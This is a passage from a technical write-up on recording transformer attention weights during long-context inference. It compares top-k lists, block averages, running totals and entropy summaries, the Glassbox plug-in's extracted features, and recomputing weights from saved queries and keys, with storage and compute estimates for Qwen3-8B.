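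Attention charts usually show a few bright spots, but the number of large weights is a poor guide to how much weight the rest of the row holds. Yang and Li illustrate this with random scores drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The number of unusually large weights then grows only with the logarithm of the row's length, but reaching 90% of the total weight takes about 61% of the tokens, or 78,000 in a row of 128,000. With a standard deviation of 3, the same formula gives 4.3%, still about 5,500 tokens.

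The number of weights, k, needed to capture a given share of a row's total depends on how quickly the weights fall when sorted from largest to smallest. Suppose the j-th largest weight is proportional to 1/j^γ. A fixed k is enough at any context length if γ is above 1, but the necessary k grows with the context if γ is below 1. By this formula, the top 64 weights hold 99% of a row of any length when γ = 2, but only 2% of a row of 128,000 when γ = 0.5.

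Heads in the same model differ widely in how many weights they need to keep. Zhu and colleagues measured what share of the attention weights in ChatGLM-6B and InternLM2-7B they could drop during prefill while every row kept at least 95% of its total weight. With a 90,000-token text, the share ranged from 27.4% for one head in the first layer to 99.8% for the most concentrated head. A row of average length has about 45,000 weights, so these two heads would need to keep about 33,000 and 90 of them respectively. A list of the 64 largest weights would be too short even for the most concentrated head.

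In most layers the average was above 90%, and it rose with the length of the text. The first layer was the exception. Synk and colleagues also found the least concentrated rows in the first layer of Llama-3-8B, while in deeper layers only a few of 4,000 tokens held 75% of the weight. A log could use a larger k for the first layer, or save its rows in another form.

In Qwen3-8B and four other models, Yang and Li counted the attention weights in each row that were at least a tenth as large as the row's largest, at context lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Heads dominated by a sink or a few tokens typically had 1 to 7 of these. At the longest contexts, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, which have many heads with broadly spread attention, had 12 to 19. A list of 64 should therefore include these large weights for most rows in the running example, but may still miss much of the total weight.

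They also tested whether short texts are enough to estimate how large k needs to be. A curve fitted to rows at 4,000 tokens missed the number of weights needed at 128,000 by a factor of more than 1.5, so it is safer to measure at the real length. The complete rows saved from eight steps to check a list of heads can also be used to calculate m for every head and any k.

Because heads differ so much, using the same k for all of them wastes space in some rows and loses most of the weight in others. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, object to a fixed k in interpretability work for this reason. They retrained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B with a penalty on each link between tokens, after which only 0.22% of the links remained in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. GPT-2 kept far less than one link per query on average, so even k = 1 would have kept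 too many. However, their texts had only 64 and 512 tokens, and a log of a retrained model records that model's attention rather than the original's.

A program can let the length of the list vary instead. It can save every weight above a floor, such as 0.0001. Since the weights sum to 1, a row has at most 10,000 of these, and any missing weight must be at or below the floor. The program can also save the largest weights until their sum reaches a target share of the total, up to a maximum number of weights. This share should be calculated without the first token, because the attention sink there may otherwise reach the target almost alone.

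### Task accuracy and a faithful record

Much of the evidence for small k comes from work on faster attention, where researchers make the model ignore all but the selected tokens and check whether it still answers correctly. Synk and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks. They limited the model to k tokens of the prompt but let it attend to everything it had generated. The table shows the share of the context the model needed to reach 95% of its normal score, and the number of tokens in a row of 128,000 calculated from that share.

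| Task | Share of weights needed | Tokens out of 128,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one planted fact | 0.001% | 1 |
| Tracking variables | 0.11% | 141 |
| Answering questions | 0.23% | 294 |
| Finding several facts | 0.27% | 346 |
| Counting words | 8.87% | 11,400 |

At 65,536 tokens, the average score over all 13 tasks was 67.8 with two tokens kept per row, compared with 78.9 for full attention. The results at 131,072 tokens, close to the running example's length, are erratic. The score was 73.6 with k = 128 but 58.5 with k = 8,192, and full attention scored 75.2. Keeping more tokens per row should not lower the score that much, so these figures are a weak basis for choosing k at this length.

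*The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li et al., 2025) compares six methods of dropping attention links on three model families and nine tasks. When a question had one answer in one place, the models did almost as well with 5% of the links. When they had to answer several questions, accuracy fell substantially with 10–20% of the links. On tasks that required combining scattered facts or reading most of the text, some methods did worse even with 33–50%. Most of these methods select groups of tokens instead of the k largest weights, and this may cause part of the loss.

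To hold the relative loss of accuracy at about 20%, the models needed roughly a tenth of the weights in each row at 16,000 tokens, a fifteenth at 32,000 and a twentieth at 64,000. That is about 1,600, 2,100 and 3,200 weights per row, so k should grow with the context, but more slowly.

Such experiments show that a model could have answered with fewer tokens, but a log is meant to record what the model attended to in a particular run. In that run it attended to all of the tokens, and the dropped ones may have changed the head's output without changing the answer. Two weights are therefore not an adequate record of a row, even if the model keeps 86% of its score with them.

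Dropping weights can improve an answer. Yang and Li analyse a case in which one token holds the answer and thousands of others add noise. Keeping only the top k weights removes most of the noise, which makes the answer clearer, but it hurts performance on tasks that need the average of all the tokens. They could not predict from this analysis which real tasks would benefit. A log that omits the noise, though, is an incomplete record of what happened.

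A high m doesn't guarantee good task accuracy either. Nawrot and colleagues tested FlexPrefill, which selects tokens until they reach a target share of the weight. It did no better than a similar method with a fixed budget, and often did worse. They suspect that sinks used up much of the target while the tokens that mattered were in the tail. They also note that nobody has measured how close the selection that keeps the most weight is to the one that best preserves accuracy.

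### Stream

Stream, the method by Rosser and colleagues, finds important links without scoring every pair of tokens. It adapts HiP Attention, a method by Lee and colleagues for speeding up models, and selects blocks of text instead of single tokens:

1. Cut the text into blocks, for example of 32 tokens (about a sentence) or 128 (about a paragraph).
2. For one block of queries, divide the text into k equal spans.
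3. Cut each span in half. In each half, take the first block that the causal mask allows, and find the largest dot product between one of its keys and one of the queries.
4. Keep the k halves with the largest results and discard the others. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until each remaining span is a single block.
5. Do this for every block of queries in every head, and run the model with attention limited to the selected blocks.
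6. Use binary search to find the smallest k with which the model still generates two tokens in a row that match its original output.

The running example has 4,000 blocks of 32 tokens, so step 4 takes 12 rounds. With k = 16, each block of queries requires 2 × 16 × 12 = 384 block comparisons, while scoring everything would require up to 4,000. For a fixed k, time grows in proportion to T log T and memory in proportion to T. One run takes less than twice as long as a normal pass through the model, according to Rosser and colleagues, but step 6 requires a new run for each k tested.

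The search is fast, but it only estimates the top k blocks because step 3 uses a single block to evaluate half a span. If a relevant sentence is in a different block of that half, the search can discard it in the first round without scoring it.

Rosser and colleagues tested Stream on reasoning traces of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Stream removed 97% to 99% of the links, and the model still produced two matching tokens. The blocks that received the most attention in the complete tables still stood out. The selection took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the tables, mainly because each entry represents a block of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of tokens.

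In needle tests with Gemma 3 1B, Stream removed 90% to 96% of the links at lengths up to 20,000 tokens but kept the links to the needle. In one 1,000-token test, the model found the needle with k = 6 but not with k = 3. Removing the links selected at k = 3 from those selected at k = 6 left the links that accounted for the different result. The information appeared to reach the output by two routes, one through two blocks in the middle of the text and one through the last few blocks.

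Rosser and colleagues say that Stream makes no causal claims. It finds one set of links that still lets the model produce the same two tokens, but the original run may have relied on others. It also ignores the parts of the model outside attention. Two tokens are a weak test for a long answer, since many answers begin with a stock phrase that the model can produce using little of the document. However, they found that once two tokens matched, the model usually reproduced the whole output at any larger k.

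A fixed k also prunes a larger share of blocks towards the end of the text. With k = 40, a query block with 100 earlier blocks keeps 40% of them, but one with 4,000 keeps 1%. In the needle tests, this weakened retrieval of needles near the end of longer texts, with failures above 8,000 tokens. Rosser and colleagues suggest letting k vary. In the running example, all the generated tokens are in the last 250 blocks, where the share pruned is largest. A user who needs only those tokens' rows should therefore choose k for those rows alone.

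Stream does not prune the first three layers, because doing so damages the model. A fused kernel can still run these layers without storing their tables, but this does not identify their important links. Saving their rows in full would take 1.6 TB for Qwen3-8B (arithmetic).

### What the list leaves out

The most serious loss is of small weights that matter together. A model that summarizes a chapter may spread its attention over thousands of tokens, none with a weight large enough to be saved. Draye and colleagues stress that even small weights let information pass between tokens. The saved weights still put an upper limit on the attention a passage received, because each missing weight is at most as large as the smallest saved one, and all the missing weights add up to 1 − m. If the smallest saved weight in a row is 0.0004 and no weights were saved for a 200-token passage, that passage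 received at most 0.08, or 1 − m if that is less.

Errors grow when the weights that one token receives are summed over many rows. A token that receives 0.00005 from each of the 8,000 generated tokens in a head receives 0.4 in total, but it never appears in the log if the smallest saved weight in every row is 0.0001. The sum of the saved weights is therefore only a lower bound on the true total. This makes a top-k record a poor basis for finding receiver heads, whose score depends on such totals, although k = 1 is enough for scoring retrieval heads.

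The list also can't give the exact entropy of a row, −Σ a_j ln a_j, which measures how evenly the row spreads its weight. The entropy depends partly on how the remaining 1 − m is divided among the other tokens, which the list doesn't record. For the concentrated row in the table above, the entropy is between 1.87 and 2.10, which is precise enough for most purposes, but for the diffuse row it could be anywhere from 7.06 to 8.84 (arithmetic).

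Sinks and neighbouring tokens appear on the list in almost every row. Zhu and colleagues found that many heads give most of their weight to a window of recent tokens and a few positions that attract attention from the whole text. With k = 16, these tokens could fill the list and exclude the passage a user is looking for. A program can save the first token's weight in a separate field, skip the most recent tokens, and keep the k largest of the remaining weights.

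### Models that attend to only k tokens

In a model such as DeepSeek-V3.2, each token attends only to the k earlier tokens that the lightning indexer selects. If the log saves at least k weights per row, it contains every weight in the row, so m is 1 and the error bounds are zero. Column totals and entropy are then also exact, apart from rounding.

Such a record still omits how the model chose those tokens, which only the indexer's scores can show. A program could save only the scores of the highest-ranked tokens that the indexer rejected. Saving 64 of these per layer for each generated token, at 6 bytes each, would add 111 MB over 8,000 tokens in a model with 36 such layers.

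## Reducing the weights to summaries as they are computed

A top-k record can't give the exact total attention a token received or the exact entropy of a row. But a program can compute both while the complete row is still on the GPU and then discard the weights. The table gives the size of three such summaries for the running example (arithmetic).

| Summary | Generated rows | Prompt and generated rows |
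|---|---|---|
| Averages over blocks of 20 by 20 tokens, 2 bytes each | 5.7 GB | 47 GB |
| Total attention received by each token in each head, 4 bytes each | 590 MB | 590 MB |
| Entropy of each row, 2 bytes each | 18 MB | 295 MB |

The second scoring pass slows decoding as much as before, but much less data leaves the GPU. At 50 tokens a second, the block averages come to 37 MB/s, compared with 14.7 GB/s for the weights themselves.

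### Averages over blocks

A 20-by-20 block covers the weights that 20 neighbouring tokens give to 20 earlier ones, or roughly how much one sentence attends to another. During decoding, the program keeps one sum for each group of 20 earlier tokens. After every 20 rows, it divides the sums by 400, sends the averages to the host and resets the sums to zero. The prompt has 6,000 groups and the output has 400, so each head produces 400 × 6,000 + 400 × 401/2 = 2.48 million averages.

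Averaging the keys of each group first and scoring only the averages would be faster, but it gives a different result because of the exponential in the softmax. For example, two tokens with scores of 4 and 0 have exponentials of 54.6 and 1, which average 27.8, while the exponential of their average score, 2, is 7.4.

The groups can also follow real sentences. The program can find the prompt's sentence boundaries before generation starts, then close a group in the output whenever the model finishes a sentence. At 29 tokens per sentence, the averages take about 2.7 GB (calculated). These averages are also the input for scoring receiver heads.

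Averaging can hide a single large weight. Suppose one generated token gives a weight of 0.8 to one word of a sentence, and the other 19 rows in the block give that sentence no weight. The average is 0.8/400 = 0.002, the same as if all 20 rows each spread a total weight of 0.04 evenly over the sentence. The block stands out in both cases, since the mean weight in a long row is only 0.0000078, but the average doesn't show whether the weight was concentrated on one word, or which one. A lone weight of 0.01 is harder to find because it raises the average to only about three times that mean. Also saving the largest weight in each block distinguishes concentrated weight from evenly spread weight, but doubles the record to 11.4 GB.

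The attention sink causes a similar problem in the first block. If the first token receives half of the weight in every row, it adds 0.025 to the block's average and obscures the weight on the rest of the opening sentence. Saving the first token's weight separately takes only 18 MB for the generated rows.

### Running totals

The total attention that token j receives in one head is the sum of its column in the table of weights:

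r_j = a_jj + a_(j+1)j + … + a_Tj

The program keeps one such total per token and head and adds each new row of weights to the totals. Their size depends on the number of tokens, not the number of rows added, so doubling the output to 16,000 tokens adds only 37 MB. We calculate that updating the totals takes about 0.6 milliseconds per step on an A100.

The totals need 4 bytes because a 2-byte format loses small additions. Bfloat16 has 8 significant bits, so a total of equal weights stops growing after about 256 additions, far fewer than the 8,000 rows the example adds.

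If the record includes the prompt's rows, early tokens get high totals simply because more rows can reach them. They also appear in the shortest rows, where each token's share is larger. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, calculate what each token would receive if every row spread its weight evenly. In a text of T tokens, token j would get

1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/T

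The next table compares this with the totals for "The door is open".

| | The | door | is | open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total received | 2.17 | 1.01 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Total under even attention | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Ratio | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.79 |

"The" receives over three times as much attention as "is", but almost all of that comes from its position. The ratio corrects for position, and "is" ranks highest. If each token in a 128,000-token text spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token would receive a total of 12.3 and a token halfway through would receive 0.69 (calculated here).

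The effect disappears for the prompt if the program adds up only the generated rows, because each of the 8,000 rows includes a weight for every prompt token. Under even attention, each prompt token would then receive a total of 0.065, regardless of its position. Generated tokens would still receive different totals, and one halfway through the output would receive about half as much as a prompt token. This correction does not remove the attention sink.

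### Entropy

The entropy of a row is 0 if one token has all the weight and ln i if all i tokens have the same weight. Since ln a_ij = s_ij − LSE_i and the weights sum to 1, the formula −Σ a_ij ln a_ij becomes

entropy of row i = LSE_i − Σ a_ij s_ij

For "open", the log-sum-exp of the scores is 2.627 and their weighted average is 1.462, so the entropy is 2.627 − 1.462 = 1.165. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret. Here it is 3.2, so the row is about as spread out as one that divides its weight evenly among 3.2 tokens.

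A strong sink makes very different rows look alike. Consider two invented rows that both give the first token 0.95. One spreads the remaining 0.05 over 10 tokens and the other over 10,000. Their entropies are 0.31 and 0.66, equivalent to 1.4 and 1.9 tokens, so both look sharply focused. If the log also holds the first token's weight, a_1, the entropy H of the whole row gives the entropy of the rest:

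(H + a_1 ln a_1) / (1 − a_1) + ln(1 − a_1)

This comes to 2.3 for the first row and 9.2 for the second, or 10 and 10,000 tokens.

### Extracting summaries without the table

Some summaries don't require the table of weights. Glassbox, a plug-in that vLLM (2026) announced in March 2026, computes several of these while vLLM serves a model.

The method relies on multiplying the table by vectors. If Q and K hold one head's queries and keys, the table of raw scores is S = QKᵀ, apart from the division by √d, and its product with a vector v is

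S·v = Q·(Kᵀ·v)

The right-hand side combines all the keys into one vector of 128 numbers, then multiplies each query by it. For 128,000 tokens, this takes about 33 million multiplications, while building the table takes 2.1 trillion (arithmetic).

This form of the product ignores the causal mask. If v consists of ones, S·v adds up each row of scores. The scores for "door" on the four tokens are 2, 1, 3 and 0, so the result is 6, but the model uses only the first two scores, which add up to 3. A program can apply the mask with nearly the same amount of compute by keeping a running sum of the keys and multiplying each query by the sum up to its own position.

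Glassbox finds the table's leading singular values by repeating such products with S and its transpose. The first value measures how much of the table a single pattern can reproduce when scaled separately for each row, and the second measures how much the next pattern adds. A high ratio of the first to the second indicates that one pattern dominates.

vLLM shows this ratio for one head per layer of OPT-125m, a small model, while it generated 64 tokens. In layer 1 the ratio stayed between 12.5 and 14.4, which the announcement attributes to a fixed pattern such as attention to the start token. In layer 3 it fell from 12.2 to 5.3 as the text became more varied, and in layer 7 it never exceeded 1.6.

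These ratios describe raw scores, which can differ greatly even if the weights are the same. The scores (1, 0, 2, 1) and (11, 10, 12, 11) give identical weights, because the softmax cancels a constant added to every score in a row. That constant still affects the singular values, so a high ratio may come from a part of the scores that has no effect on the model's attention.

To summarize the weights, glassbox runs a fused kernel with probe vectors in place of the value vectors. The kernel normally returns Σ a_ij v_j for each row. If v_j is 1 for tokens in a chosen passage and 0 for all others, this sum is the row's exact total attention to the passage. With "The door" as the passage, the row for "open" returns 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.27. A kernel built for value vectors of 128 numbers can handle 128 passages in one run. The keys can also serve as probes. Multiplying the result by the row's query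 and dividing by √d then gives Σ a_ij s_ij, which is used to compute the entropy.

The announcement lists five groups of features, each with its own switch.

| Setting | Table it uses | What it extracts |
|---|---|---|
| `spectral` | Raw scores | Leading singular values |
| `selfattn` | Weights | Weight that each token gives itself |
| `laplacian` | Weights | Attention that each token receives, minus its weight on itself |
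| `tracker` | Weights | Measures of symmetry between the table and its transpose |
| `routing` | Weights, rescaled by the attention each token receives | Leading singular values and measures of asymmetry |

Users also choose the layers and heads, the number of singular values and the interval between extractions. In the sample configuration, the `spectral` group runs every 32 decoding steps on four heads, and the heavier `routing` group runs every 64 steps on one head. Glassbox can write the results to a file or send them to a monitoring system. According to vLLM, Glassbox works without changes on GPT-2 and on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which uses grouped-query attention.

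The interval between extractions matters most for the features that use weights. A probe run computes every score without storing the table, so its compute grows with the square of the text's length. A run for one head at 128,000 tokens takes about 13 milliseconds on an A100 at half its peak rate. Probing one head in each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers once every 64 steps adds about a minute to an answer that takes 160 seconds to generate. Finding singular values takes several runs per extraction (arithmetic).

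Glassbox also has to collect the queries, because the KV cache doesn't hold them. At the end of the example, the queries take 1.2 GB for one head per layer, or 37.7 GB for all heads, which is twice the size of the cache. The launch command in the announcement includes `--enforce-eager`, which turns off CUDA graphs and can slow down every step, even those without an extraction. Despite its name, this option does not switch the model to eager attention.

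vLLM leaves measurements of the overhead to a later post, and none has turned up so far. The benchmark that Ko and Chen link to for vLLM Hook covers hidden states rather than attention summaries. The glassbox announcement itself appears in preview copies of the vLLM blog but not in vLLM's *All Posts*, the blog's own list, so its details may still change.

### Evidence from hallucination tests

Glassbox is meant to help detect hallucinations, which are answers that contain false or unsupported claims. Dahlem and colleagues tested several of its features for this purpose. On HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers, average entropy was nearly useless because it differed by only 0.04 standard deviations between the two kinds of answer. Conductance, which is low when attention hardly crosses between one group of tokens and the rest, differed by 2.6 standard deviations.

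Much of that larger difference may be due to answer length. Hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than correct ones, and length alone separates the two with an AUROC of 0.96. When Dahlem and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, conductance and a measure based on the second singular value scored between 0.66 and 0.79 on five newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, another benchmark, the results were close to chance.

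The effect also changed direction, with hallucinated answers tending to have low conductance on HaluEval but high conductance on MedHallu, a set of medical questions. The AUROC figures assume the better direction is already known, so a working detector would need labelled examples for each kind of task. Dahlem and colleagues suggest using 50 to 100.

These tests used full attention tables for short answers that came with the benchmarks. The median answer length ranged from 7 to 31 tokens across benchmarks. The summaries may behave differently on a 128,000-token text that the model partly wrote.

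### Different patterns with the same summary

Suppose a contract mentions an old price and a new price in the same sentence, and two generated tokens in the same block attend only to those prices. The table shows two invented attention patterns for these tokens.

| | Pattern A: old price | Pattern A: new price | Pattern B: old price | Pattern B: new price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generated token | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
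| Second generated token | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total received | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The patterns differ in which token attended most to which price, but their summaries are identical. In both patterns, each price receives a total weight of 1.0 and each row has an entropy of 0.33. The block average is also the same, and the singular values match because swapping two rows doesn't change them. The largest weight in the block is 0.9 in both, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

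Dahlem and colleagues prove that singular values also can't show which of two tokens attends to the other, because a table and its transpose have the same singular values. This ambiguity matters less in a model with a causal mask, where a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, but the mask does not prevent the swap in the contract example.

The program also can't rebuild a summary that nobody chose beforehand. It can combine averages over blocks of 20 into averages over blocks of 40, but it can't split them into blocks of 10 or use them to calculate the entropy of a row. A total for the whole answer doesn't show how much attention a token received during the first paragraph. If the program saved a copy of the totals after each paragraph, subtracting one copy from the next would give the attention received in between. Each copy takes up to 590 MB, so an answer of 20 paragraphs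 would need up to 11.8 GB.

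## Recomputing the weights later from saved queries and keys

Someone who finds an odd passage in a model's answer may want to inspect a head or row missing from the log. With saved queries and keys, a program can compute any weight from one query, one key and the row's log-sum-exp. This record of queries and keys is also small, since each query in Qwen3-8B has 128 numbers, while the last attention row in the example has 128,000 weights.

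The KV cache holds keys but not queries, so a saved cache is not enough to recompute the attention weights. The user must also save the queries or enough data to recompute them.

### Four things to save

The table compares four choices for the running example (arithmetic). The operations are the multiplications and additions needed later to recompute the generated tokens' rows in all heads. The times assume an A100 running at half its peak arithmetic rate, as in the earlier estimates, and exclude loading the data.

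| Saved data | Size | Later operations | Time on an A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | 0.5 MB | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | 42 s |
| KV cache and token IDs | 18.9 GB | 7.0 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 s |
| Keys of all tokens, queries of generated tokens | 11.8 GB | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 s |
| Input states of every layer | 37.7 GB | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 s |

**Token IDs.** At 4 bytes each, the IDs of 128,000 tokens take 512 KB. To get the weights back, the user replays the whole text through the model. The output is already known, so all tokens go through in parallel, as in prefill. Qwen3-8B has 6.95 billion parameters outside its embeddings, and each takes one multiplication and one addition per token:

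2 × 6.95 × 10⁹ × 128,000 = 1.8 × 10¹⁵

Attention takes more. For each weight, the model does 2 × 128 operations to compute the score and another 2 × 128 to add the value vector to the output. With 9.44 trillion weights, this makes

512 × 9.44 × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10¹⁵

If the prompt's KV cache and the token IDs are saved, only the 8,000 generated tokens need to be replayed. The replay takes 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations for the model's parameters and 5.9 × 10¹⁴ for the 1.14 trillion attention weights. Only the prompt's part of the cache, 17.7 GB, has to be saved, because the replay recomputes the generated tokens' keys and values.

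A fused kernel doesn't write out the attention weights during a replay either, so recording them requires a second scoring pass. This adds 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations to each kind of replay.

**Keys and queries.** The two parts take

keys: 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 128,000 bytes = 9.44 GB

queries: 36 × 32 × 128 × 2 × 8,000 bytes = 2.36 GB

The program computes the scores, at 256 operations per weight, and turns them into weights without running the model again. Saving the last prompt token's query takes another 295 KB and lets the program recompute the row of weights that helped to choose the first generated token.

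**Input states.** Each layer computes its queries, keys and values from one input vector of 4,096 numbers per token. Saving these vectors for all 36 layers takes 36 × 4,096 × 2 × 128,000 bytes, or 37.7 GB. *AnchorKV* also gives their size as exactly twice that of the KV cache for Qwen3-8B. Computing the keys of all tokens and the queries of the generated tokens adds about 5 × 10¹³ operations to the scoring.

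For the generated rows alone, the states take three times as much space as the queries and keys, with little added benefit. They are the better choice if the user also wants the prompt's rows, because saving queries and keys for all 128,000 tokens takes 47.2 GB, while the states take 37.7 GB and can be used to compute every token's queries, keys and values. In Qwen3-0.6B, the states take a third of the space of the queries and keys (arithmetic).

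A user can also save the states of only some layers and replay the layers in between. *AnchorKV* calls the saved states anchors. If a model's states have D numbers and the program saves those of every s-th layer, the anchors take less space than the KV cache when

s > D / (2 · H_kv · d)

The right-hand side is 2 for Qwen3-8B and ranges from 0.5 to 3.5 across the models that *AnchorKV* compares. For Qwen3-8B, the saving therefore starts with an anchor at every third layer. With an anchor at every fourth layer, its states take 9.4 GB. Examining one layer then requires replaying at most three others, but examining all 36 still requires replaying 27, about three quarters of a full replay (arithmetic).

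Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, propose keeping one vector per token for all layers, which would take 1.05 GB here. *AnchorKV* classes this as storing a single anchor at the first layer and replaying all the later ones. In Qwen3-8B, the first layer's input is the token's embedding, which the model looks up from the token ID. The stored vectors would therefore hold no more information than the token IDs, which take up half a megabyte.

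### Where to capture the queries

Between its input state h and the attention scores, a layer of Qwen3-8B carries out these steps:

x = norm(h)

q = rotate(norm_q(W_q x), position)

k = rotate(norm_k(W_k x), position)

v = W_v x

The program should save each query after normalization and rotation, because the cached keys have normally been through both. *RISK-KV* (2026), a paper on rebuilding lost cache entries, confirms that keys in a standard cache are already rotated.

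The rotation turns each pair of numbers in a query or key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens. For example, suppose a pair turns by one radian per position and is (1, 0) in both the query and the key before rotation. With the query at position 10 and the key at position 9, the rotated pairs are one radian apart and their dot product is cos 1 = 0.54. If the program leaves the query unrotated, which is equivalent to placing its token at position 0, the product is cos 9 = −0.91. The resulting weights look plausible but are wrong.

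A tool that captured the queries too early has lost no information if it also saved the positions. The program can apply the missing steps later or, as *RISK-KV* does, rotate the cached keys back by the same angles. It must also account for YaRN, which multiplies queries and keys by about 1.14 each for a fourfold context extension, usually as part of the rotation. Omitting this factor from only the queries or only the keys makes every score 12% too small (arithmetic).

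Qasim and colleagues point out that some sliding-window layers rotate a key by its position within the window, so rebuilding that key from a saved state also requires that position.

Some tools already capture queries and keys. The vLLM Hook plug-in saves them for chosen heads, and ProjectDMX lists queries, keys and values among the tensors that DMI captures in both prefill and decoding. vLLM's built-in feature covers only prompt tokens, but it could supply the input states if a user submits the prompt and the finished answer together as a new prompt, which requires a full replay.

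Saving queries and keys creates little enough traffic for any link. Each decoding step produces 295 KB of queries, or 14.7 MB/s at 50 tokens a second, which is a thousandth of the rate that the weights reach at the end of the example. The keys can stay in the cache until generation ends, and copying all 9.4 GB of them over PCIe 4.0 then takes 0.3 seconds. Prefill can be recorded too, because its queries total 35.4 GB over about 40 seconds, or 0.9 GB/s (arithmetic).

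### Recomputing in tiles

The saved data are small, but the weights they produce are as large as ever. A program that recomputes all the rows and writes them to disk ends up with the same 2.29 TB. It should instead compute a small part of the table, take what the analysis needs, and discard the rest:

1. During generation, save each token's query and the log-sum-exp of its row for every head. When generation ends, save the keys.
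2. Later, load the keys of one key-value head in one layer (32.8 MB) and the queries of the four heads that share it (8.2 MB).
3. Take a tile, for example 1,000 queries and 4,000 keys, which needs 16 MB at 4 bytes per score. Compute the scores and divide them by √128.
4. Mask any key that comes after the query's token.
5. Turn each remaining score into a weight, exp(s − LSE).
6. Add the tile to the results, such as the attention on each passage or the largest weights so far, and overwrite it with the next tile.
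7. Repeat for all tiles and all 288 key-value heads.

Saving the log-sum-exp takes only 37 MB for the generated rows and halves the later work. Without it, the program must go through all the keys twice, first to find each row's denominator and then to compute the weights, which raises the total from 2.9 × 10¹⁴ to 5.9 × 10¹⁴ operations (arithmetic). The saved value also helps catch errors. If a row's weights recomputed with it don't add up to about 1, a likely cause is a missing rotation, a missing mask or a mismatch between queries and keys. Small differences remain even when the recomputation is correct, because the original run may have rounded its numbers differently.

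Recomputing the weights of a single head is fast. Computing all 8,000 rows takes under two milliseconds on the A100, and reading the head's 35 MB of queries and keys takes about five milliseconds from a drive that delivers 7 GB/s. Recomputing one row from every head is slower because it requires the keys of every layer. Reading those 9.4 GB takes 1.3 seconds from the same drive, compared with 0.04 seconds for the 295 MB of finished weights (arithmetic).

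The order of the data in the file therefore matters. Keys arrive token by token, but an analysis usually needs one head's keys for all tokens. If the program sorts the keys by layer and head before writing them, each head's keys can be read in one continuous pass.

### Caches that store a compressed vector

Some models cache one compressed vector per token and layer, called a latent, instead of keys and values, and compute the keys and values of all heads from it. DeepSeek-V2 introduced this design, and Qasim and colleagues put the saving in cache memory at 93.3%. *AnchorKV* describes the latent as "a learned residual checkpoint", meaning that it serves the same purpose as a saved input state but is smaller because the model learned the compression during training.

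The smaller model DeepSeek-V2-Lite caches a latent c of 512 numbers and a separate rotated key r of 64 numbers, both shared by all 16 heads in the layer. Each head's query has 192 numbers, of which 128 belong to the latent part (q_c) and 64 to the rotated part (q_r). The score is

s_ij = (q_c,i · W c_j + q_r,i · r_j) / √192

where W is the head's own matrix for turning a latent into a key. Any extra scale factor that the model uses for long contexts comes on top. Since q · (W c) equals (Wᵀ q) · c, a program can transform the query once and multiply it directly by all the latents, without building any keys.

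Fast decoding kernels use the same shortcut, but the transformed query has 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per head, three times as many as the original. It is better to log the original query, with the rotation already applied to its 64 positional numbers, and apply Wᵀ later.

For a model that selects tokens, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, the log must also include the selected positions or the indexer's own queries and keys. Otherwise, a program that recomputes the weights would score every cached token and assign weight to tokens the layer never read.

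### When saved weights take less space

For a few rows, the weights themselves are smaller than the keys needed to recompute them. Suppose the log covers n rows of one head, each with about T weights. The weights take n · T numbers, while the keys and queries take T · d + n · d. The weights are smaller when

n · T < T · d + n · d

n < d · T / (T − d)

At long context the fraction T / (T − d) is almost 1, so the limit is about d, or 128 rows for Qwen3-8B. If the log covers all four heads that share a key, the weights take four times as much space while the keys take the same amount, and the limit falls to about d/4, or 32 rows. Storing weights in 8-bit codes and keys in 16 bits doubles both limits.

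The table applies this to several records from the earlier sections (arithmetic). The sizes for 40 heads are for the worst case, in which no two heads share a key.

| Record | As weights | As queries and keys |
|---|---|---|
| 40 heads, last prompt token | 9.6 MB | 1.2 GB |
| All heads, 8 steps | 2.3 GB | 9.4 GB |
| 40 heads, all generated tokens | 79 GB | 1.4 GB |
| All heads, every 29th generated token | 79 GB | 9.5 GB |
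| All heads, all generated tokens | 2.29 TB | 11.8 GB |
| All heads, prompt and generated tokens | 18.9 TB | 47.2 GB |

A detector that reads one row per head should therefore store weights, while a log of a whole answer should store queries and keys. For the generated tokens, the queries and keys of all 1,152 heads take less space than the 11.9 GB needed for complete rows from six heads. They also take less space than a top-k record when k is 213 or more, but a top-k record with k = 64 is smaller, at 3.5 GB.

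When a log covers all heads, the limit is H_kv · d / H rows. This is 8 rows for the full-attention layers of gpt-oss-120b and 64 for those of Qwen3.5-9B. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the 576 cached numbers replace the keys, so the limit is 576/16 = 36 rows.

Several answers about the same document can share the prompt's keys, which saves even more space. The shared keys take 8.8 GB, and each answer of 8,000 tokens adds 2.9 GB for its own queries and keys. Ten such answers work out to 38 GB, compared with 22.9 TB for their attention weights. If a service already keeps the document's KV cache, the prompt's keys take no extra space.

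Saved queries and keys also allow analyses that nobody planned. A user can score a new set of heads after reading the answer, replace a 20-token block average with the exact weights behind it, or measure how much attention a passage received from tokens that a top-k list would have cut off. The user cannot recompute the attention rows for the prompt's own tokens unless the log includes the prompt's queries.

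### Scaling weights by their values

Saving the value vectors too raises the record from 11.8 to 21.2 GB and allows a better measure than the weight alone. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it brings into the output gives

value-scaled weight = a_ij · |W_o v_j|

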